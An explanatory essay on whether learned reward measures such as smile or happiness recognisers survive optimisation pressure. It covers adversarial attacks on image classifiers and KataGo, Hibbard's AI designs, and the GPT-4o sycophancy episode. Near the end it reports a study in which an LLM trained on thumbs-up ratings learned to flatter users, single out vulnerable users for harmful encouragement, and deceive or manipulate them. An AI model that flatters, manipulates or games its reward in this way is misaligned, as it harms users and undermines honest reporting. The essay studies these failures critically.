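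Robustness training removed most of the extra variety, but even the most robust networks accepted vastly more pictures than people would. The search for a horse or a dog produced static with an ordinary network, while one of the most robust networks produced some recognisable horses, dogs and deer, though its pictures for other categories still looked like noise.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy generally accepted a narrower range of pictures, although none had been trained specifically to do so. Salvatore and colleagues think the excess variety makes networks easy to fool, since a network that accepts almost anything as a cat will also accept a picture very close to any given picture of a dog. The correlation supports this but doesn't prove it. CLIP also accepted too wide a range. The search found static that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom", and this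 static was as varied as the static CLIP matched to a string of random letters.

### A defence that seemed to work

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes roughly the hypothesis that a recogniser is safe once its mistakes make sense to people, and presents a defence built to support it. The network processes several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise and jitter, an idea taken from the small movements of human eyes. It then combines the predictions of its different layers in a way meant to stop any one layer from dominating. The paper describes this as an attempt to resist Goodhart's law.

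The results looked excellent. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their network, without adversarial training, had a robust accuracy of about 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 categories. When they searched for images that the network would put in a chosen category, they got ones that people could recognise.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence from the published code. Their versions scored 62 and 48 per cent under the standard attack, but only 11 and 14 per cent under a better one.

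The defence had mostly made its mistakes harder to find, because its randomness and unusual way of combining verdicts made it hard to calculate which change would do the most damage. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used existing techniques to get around this. They replaced the combining rule with a simple average, found alterations that fooled this easier version, and used them against the original. They also averaged their calculations over many random runs and searched for longer.

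Some of the successful alterations still looked meaningful to people, so meaningful mistakes are weak evidence of robustness. The defence did have uses, such as turning recognisers into simple image generators. Fort also found a bug in the first version of the attackers' re-evaluation, which had allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Even experts can overestimate or underestimate how robust a small image classifier is.

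### Superhuman Go programs

Go programs are a good test of whether capability brings robustness, because the best of them are far stronger than any person and the rules settle who won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker led KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the group, which KataGo had badly misjudged the danger to. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

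KataGo plays at a superhuman level if it searches about 64 positions before each move. The original attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to include examples of the ring attack in the program's training. Another was to put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of training against steadily improving attackers. Both defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but newly trained attackers still won many games. The table includes a further result from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the same research.

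| Defence | New attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Example positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
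| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from taking a stone back. Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring. People could handle them all in much the same way, but what KataGo had learned about one kind of ring didn't carry over well to the next.

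The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a newer design, in case the old type caused the vulnerability. Ring attacks beat this version too. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, because a copy has the same blind spot and so never exploits it.

Greater capability helped. KataGo generally lost less often when it searched more, and the defended versions were harder to attack than the original. But KataGo, which beats every human champion in ordinary play, still lost to a strategy that any decent amateur could learn to stop.

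The newest version in these tests dates from May 2024, and more recent evidence is informal. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. He won the deciding game with calm, territorial play, but said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of winning regularly, even with the head start. A month later, the champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by playing as if they had no idea what they were doing. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that he thought this could work even if the *program* had a nine-stone head start. His remark suggests that the weakness remains, though it isn't a controlled test.

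### People can be fooled too

Hibbard compared the machine with people, who aren't perfectly robust either. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks to find small changes to pictures that would alter what people see. They showed people each changed picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine kinds of animal.

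Gaziv and colleagues found that changes to photographs designed to fool a robust network made people stop choosing the original animal about 90 per cent of the time, while changes of the same size designed to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When they designed the changes to suggest a particular animal, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. They called these short routes between categories "wormholes". The changes were slightly less than a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs, and random changes of that size had no such effect.

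The brief viewing time doesn't seem to explain this, because the results were similar when people looked for up to 0.8 seconds. The robust network had become much more like a person, but it was still easier to fool. People needed changes about twice as large before they were equally confused.

These people may not all have been wrong. If an attacker changes a picture of a dog until most people see a cat, "cat" may be a reasonable label. Using that label is harmless in a test of picture labels, but it matters more if a machine is using the picture to learn about a real animal or person.

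People also see faces in clouds, car fronts and electrical sockets, but they don't conclude that these objects are happy, because they use everything else they know to reject the first impression. A recogniser that copied only that impression would be human-like but still quite unsafe. Hibbard needs one that copies people's considered judgement. Labels for this are harder to collect because considered judgement takes longer and depends on knowing what the object is.

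### When the planner improves as well

For a fixed attack, the gap between people and recognisers has narrowed a great deal, and the remaining errors are of a different kind. A planner that exploits an ordinary network might produce static, while one that exploits a robust network is more likely to produce something that people would also mistake for a smile. This makes a lifelike doll more likely than before and a crude molecular smiley face less likely. People could reject the doll once they examined it, but the planner might have made a great many by then.

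However, the planner will change too. If the recogniser is fixed, as in Hibbard's 2001 design, all later improvement goes into finding its mistakes. His 2004 design is much better in this respect. With adversarial training, the two could improve together, because the recogniser would be trained on the planner's best attempts to fool it.

A commenter under Davis's essay noticed two obstacles to adversarial training. It needs a list of what the attacker may do, and a superintelligent planner can do almost anything. It also needs correct labels. Designers assume that a small change to a photograph leaves its label the same, but they can't assume this about objects that a planner has invented. People would have to judge those objects, which is slow, and the wormholes suggest that a good enough search could find mistakes in people's judgement too.

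Go avoids both obstacles, since the rules limit every move and determine who has won. Even so, the final attacker in the nine-round experiment had used only 26 per cent as much computing power as the program it was attacking, and the separately trained attacker had used less than 5 per cent. These figures may not carry over to recognisers of happiness. If they are any guide, a machine would have to use far more computing power to improve its recogniser than its planner used to look for mistakes, and even 20 times as much might not be enough.

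## Whether perfect recognition of smiles would be enough

Yudkowsky thought the result would be a disaster even if engineers kept the recogniser ahead of the planner and the recogniser never made a mistake about smiles. Near the end of *Magical Categories*, he grants Hibbard a concept that covers exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. He still expected a machine with its own nanotechnology to tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and then mass-produce copies.

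The recogniser makes no error here, because the smiles are real. Suppose a happy person smiles for a total of half an hour a day. A wired face smiles for all 24 hours, so wiring it gives the machine 48 times as much reward as making its owner happy, even before the machine makes any copies.

A planner that can wire a person's face into a smile can presumably control their voice and posture too. Hibbard could object that he also asked for voices and body language, and that a person with a wired face would scream, but these extra signals make the planner's task harder without changing its goal.

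A high score can come apart from what people want in three places:

- *Between a picture and a smile.* Molecular smiley faces exploit this gap, and a perfect recogniser of smiles closes it.
- *Between a smile and happiness.* Wired faces exploit this one, and so do polite smiles. Closing it takes a recogniser of happiness itself.
- *Between happiness and what people want.* A drug could make people happy in a way they would have refused beforehand.

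### Smiles as evidence of happiness

Even when no planner is manipulating them, smiles are an imperfect guide to happiness. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on whether faces reveal emotions. It separates *reliability* (people smile when they are happy) from *specificity* (people don't smile when they aren't). A machine that rewards smiles needs both, but a planner looking for the easiest way to produce smiles would mainly exploit poor specificity. Most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion.

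The evidence on reliability is better. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, covering anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. On average, people made the predicted expression in only 19 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 15 to 25 per cent depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.32, so each accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in the other.

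In two studies, researchers looked for the *Duchenne smile* in judo fighters who had just won a match. This smile raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and many people consider it the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners produced one in the first study, and 25 of 119 in the second. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' reported happiness did. A machine built to produce more Duchenne smiles could therefore start by finding the winners an audience, long before it could control their facial muscles directly.

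Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*, similarly concluded that the six emotions don't reliably occur with their predicted expressions. Their average effect size for emotions and full expressions occurring together was 0.13, rising to 0.23 when they included partial expressions. The correlation between the intensity of an emotion and the intensity of its expression was 0.30.

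Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They pointed out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in the field. They thought it would have been even larger if the analysis of happiness had included studies of amusement and studies that compare the same person at different times.

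Both sides can be right. A correlation of 0.3 is impressive for social psychology, but it's a poor basis for judging whether a particular person is happy, and a worse one for deciding what a superintelligence should produce.

Other defenders of the link think the critics concentrate too much on faces. In *What Basic Emotion Theory Really Says* (2019), Keltner, Tracy and colleagues complained of a narrow focus on the facial expressions of six emotions. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accepted that some emotions have no distinct facial expression and pointed to other signals such as voice, gaze, touch and movements of the head and body. This helps Hibbard, who had asked for voices and body language from the start.

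Newer studies are mixed on how closely facial expressions match what people feel. In *Synchronous Smiles and Hearts*, people who smiled more during a meditation with a partner rated themselves happier afterwards. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. But in *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, speakers reported more joy when the task was meant to make them joyful than when it was meant to make them angry, although the joy on their faces didn't differ significantly.

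*More than just smiling* examined 22 positive emotions. Eight had distinctive expressions that included smiling, and one of the eight was schadenfreude, or pleasure at someone else's misfortune. Gratitude and relief shared a pattern of raised eyebrows and chins. A machine that counted smiles would be poor at detecting gratitude, and it might learn to cause misfortunes because they can make other people smile.

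Happiness is probably one of the easier emotions to read, although actors can portray it without feeling it. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* found that when actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios, they portrayed only three of 13 kinds of emotion with moderate reliability and specificity, and happiness was one of them.

Yudkowsky's argument would still hold even if every smile in ordinary life came from a happy person, because the wires would produce a new kind of smile. The psychological evidence that people smile without being happy makes the problem more immediate, since even a fairly weak machine could find ways to get such smiles. It also makes the obvious repair harder, which is to train a recogniser of happiness itself. Barrett and colleagues found no objective measure of the body or brain that reliably identifies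 a particular emotion, so engineers would have to rely on what people report or what observers judge, and a planner could influence both.

### Pleasure and lasting satisfaction

In June 2006, Robin Lee Powell objected that the machine would switch on people's pleasure centres and leave them on. This objection applies even to a machine that recognises pleasure perfectly. Hibbard answered that pleasure was the wrong target. In his 2005 paper he had borrowed a distinction from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci between *hedonic* well-being, roughly pleasure, and *eudaimonic* well-being, which is closer to living a full and worthwhile life. He said the machine should look for expressions of "long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure".

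Powell objected that permanently active pleasure centres *are* long-term life satisfaction, and that if they weren't, the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard answered that the machine would use the same standard as people, who call someone satisfied with life if that person is physically and socially active, loves and is loved, does meaningful work and has interesting conversations.

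This answers the drug example well, because a person in permanent ecstasy doesn't have meaningful work or interesting conversations, so a machine that used Hibbard's standard would give them a low score. It is less convincing for the example of the satisfaction centres. The machine might alter people so that they led busy, affectionate lives and found deep meaning in whatever work was easiest to provide, and these people would pass every test on Hibbard's list.

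Powell also said that the machine would lack a rich moral system like his own. Hibbard thought that a machine with extreme sympathy and liking for people would develop a moral system by dealing with them, though he was open to giving it other motives. But he wanted the machine to keep relearning what happiness looks like, so people it had altered would help set the standard by which it judged its success.

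### Two layers of learning

This relearning was the main change in the 2004 design. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard gave the machine two layers of learning. People's agreement trains the recogniser, and the happiness the recogniser detects trains the machine's behaviour.

Hibbard wanted happiness to be the only value that reinforced the machine's outward behaviour. Accurate prediction would reinforce its internal model of the world. He also wanted the machine to give heavy weight to the long term.

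Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that even if this worked, the machine would mass-produce things it classified as programmers, all saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which he chose because they are easy to make.

In the actual design, agreement trains the recogniser and doesn't directly reward the planner, but the planner may still have a reason to seek agreement. Suppose that hydrogen scores nothing today. If the planner judges every plan by today's recogniser, hydrogen will remain worthless to it whatever people later agree to. If the planner instead tries to maximise the rewards it will actually receive, it should consider what the recogniser will have learned by then. Persuading the approvers that hydrogen is happy, and then collecting hydrogen, would then score very well.

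Hibbard didn't specify in the 2004 paper which kind of planner he had in mind. The second is the more natural reading, since the machine learns from rewards supplied by the changing recogniser. His emphasis on the long term would then make matters worse, because a patient planner can spend years changing what people agree to.

### The error Hibbard admitted

By September 2012 Hibbard had found a fault of this kind himself. He explained in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that he had repeated and tidied up his 2001 idea in the 2004 paper and again in 2008. The 2008 version was a social contract requiring any mind much more intelligent than a normal human to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. An AI would learn to recognise that satisfaction in people.

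The error was that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard called this an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning, which Marcus Hutter had described in a 2005 book and Daniel Dewey in a 2011 paper. Hibbard said that a new paper had replaced the idea in all three of his earlier publications. He still rejected the claim that his machine would cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, and linked to his old reply, but wrote that the argument was moot now that he had admitted the "true error".

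The smiley-face objection no longer mattered as a reason to reject the 2001 design, because Hibbard had withdrawn it. He was also right that his error was a different one. A machine could recognise people and their satisfaction perfectly and still remake everyone to be content with very little.

But the error is much closer to Yudkowsky's second argument than the word "moot" suggests. In both cases the recogniser is correct, and the planner changes people because that is the easiest way to get a high score. Powell had come even closer in 2006 with his satisfaction centres. The original question about smiley faces was whether a learned measure stays accurate when a planner searches for high scores, and it applies to any later design that uses such a measure.

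### Asking present people about the future

The replacement won Hibbard a prize that December. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* starts from a chicken-and-egg problem. Learning human values accurately takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already has those values. Hibbard's solution is to build two machines in sequence.

The first machine learns but doesn't act. It watches people, including their conversations with many separate AIs of about human level, and records everything in a history h. It then reports the program q that maximises

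P(h | q) × 4^(−length of q in bits),

which favours short programs that make the recorded history likely. This program is a model of the world, with a model of each person inside it. Hibbard proved that the first machine has no reason to do anything except report the best model. The history is complete before the calculation starts, so the report can't change it, and the machine makes no predictions about what its report will cause. The proof is sound as far as it goes, though the setup assumes that somebody already has safe AIs of human level to hold the conversations.

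The second machine uses the model to choose its actions in the world. To evaluate a possible future, it lets models of people as they are now explore an interactive simulation of that future, and each gives it a rating from 0 to 1. The machine averages these ratings in a way that gives more weight to improving low ones. Hibbard did not use ratings from the modelled people living in that future because this would repeat his error. The machine could alter those people until they said their future was wonderful.

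Suppose that it compares two futures:

| Future | Rating by the people living in it | Rating by people today |
|---|---|---|
| Better health and more free time | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Everyone altered to enjoy anything | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A machine that used the first column of ratings would alter everyone. Hibbard's machine uses the second, so it improves their health instead.

This fixes the error he admitted. It also deals with the smiley faces unusually directly, because the designers explicitly list the people whose ratings count. The list doesn't include molecular smiley faces or any new, easily satisfied people the machine might create. Smiley faces could affect the result only as part of a future that people today were asked to rate, and those people would presumably hate it.

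However, the design relies heavily on the modelled people. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledges that the model of the world is approximate, so the values the machine calculates from it only approximate what its designers intended. The second machine searches for the future that the modelled people rate most highly. It could therefore choose a future that is rated highly because of a mistake in the models, or one that would fool the real people too. The simulation covers only a short period at the end of each future, which gives an advantage to futures that seem good at first.

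Hibbard argued that the machine still wouldn't cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction almost the lowest possible rating, and that it wouldn't do anything else a large majority abhorred. This is fairly convincing for extinction, which a visitor would notice at once, but less so for a gradual loss that a short visit wouldn't reveal.

Hibbard also hadn't settled how the machine should keep up with changes in people's values. If it uses the values of 2012 forever, it will ignore everyone born later and everything people learn after that. He thought it should update its list and its models regularly, and suggested building the updates into the design so that the machine wouldn't decide whether to make them. At any moment the machine would still have no reason to alter people, because it would be using their current values. But if it happened to change those values,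 the changes would become part of its standard at the next update.

Hibbard acknowledged all this. He offered no proof that the second machine avoids every unintended behaviour, and he noted that imagining a future is different from living in it. Seven years later, *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019) compared the design with AI researcher Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from behaviour. Hibbard saw the agreement between the two as a form of vindication. He also wrote that his machine was computable in principle but not in practice, and left open how people today would value futures in which their values had changed.

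### A chatbot that flattered its users

Nobody has built either of Hibbard's machines, but companies train chatbots partly on whether people like the answers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

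According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations added to the flattery.

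Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its release checks, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

Hibbard's perfect recogniser would not have helped here. A thumbs-up is easy to recognise, and the users who gave one presumably did like the answer, but an answer people like can still be bad for them. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a test that isolated the ratings, so we can't tell from this case how much of the flattery the ratings caused. The episode also ended harmlessly in one important respect, because OpenAI could bring back the old model.

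OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Hibbard had proposed almost exactly this in 2004. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

An experiment from the previous year had isolated this kind of feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, who in about 128,000 opening situations wanted therapy, political discussion, help with a booking or advice about a risky choice.

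Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the simulated users reward such answers, while the other 98 per cent rewarded good advice. The model learned to use the users' descriptions to tell the two groups apart. It behaved well with almost everyone but encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable minority. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

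The advice conversations came closest to the error that Hibbard admitted in 2012. The simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks and talk users into it. It changed what users did so that they would be easier to please. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup was unrealistic, and they ran no experiments with real users. Their results show that such training can produce this behavior, but not how often it does.

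Their attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant, whose booking tool always failed, from falsely telling users that a booking had gone through. Instead, it learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

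These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so they don't test whether rewarding long-term satisfaction would help. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but the training was too unstable for them to conclude much. They expected better long-term training methods to make manipulation more effective.
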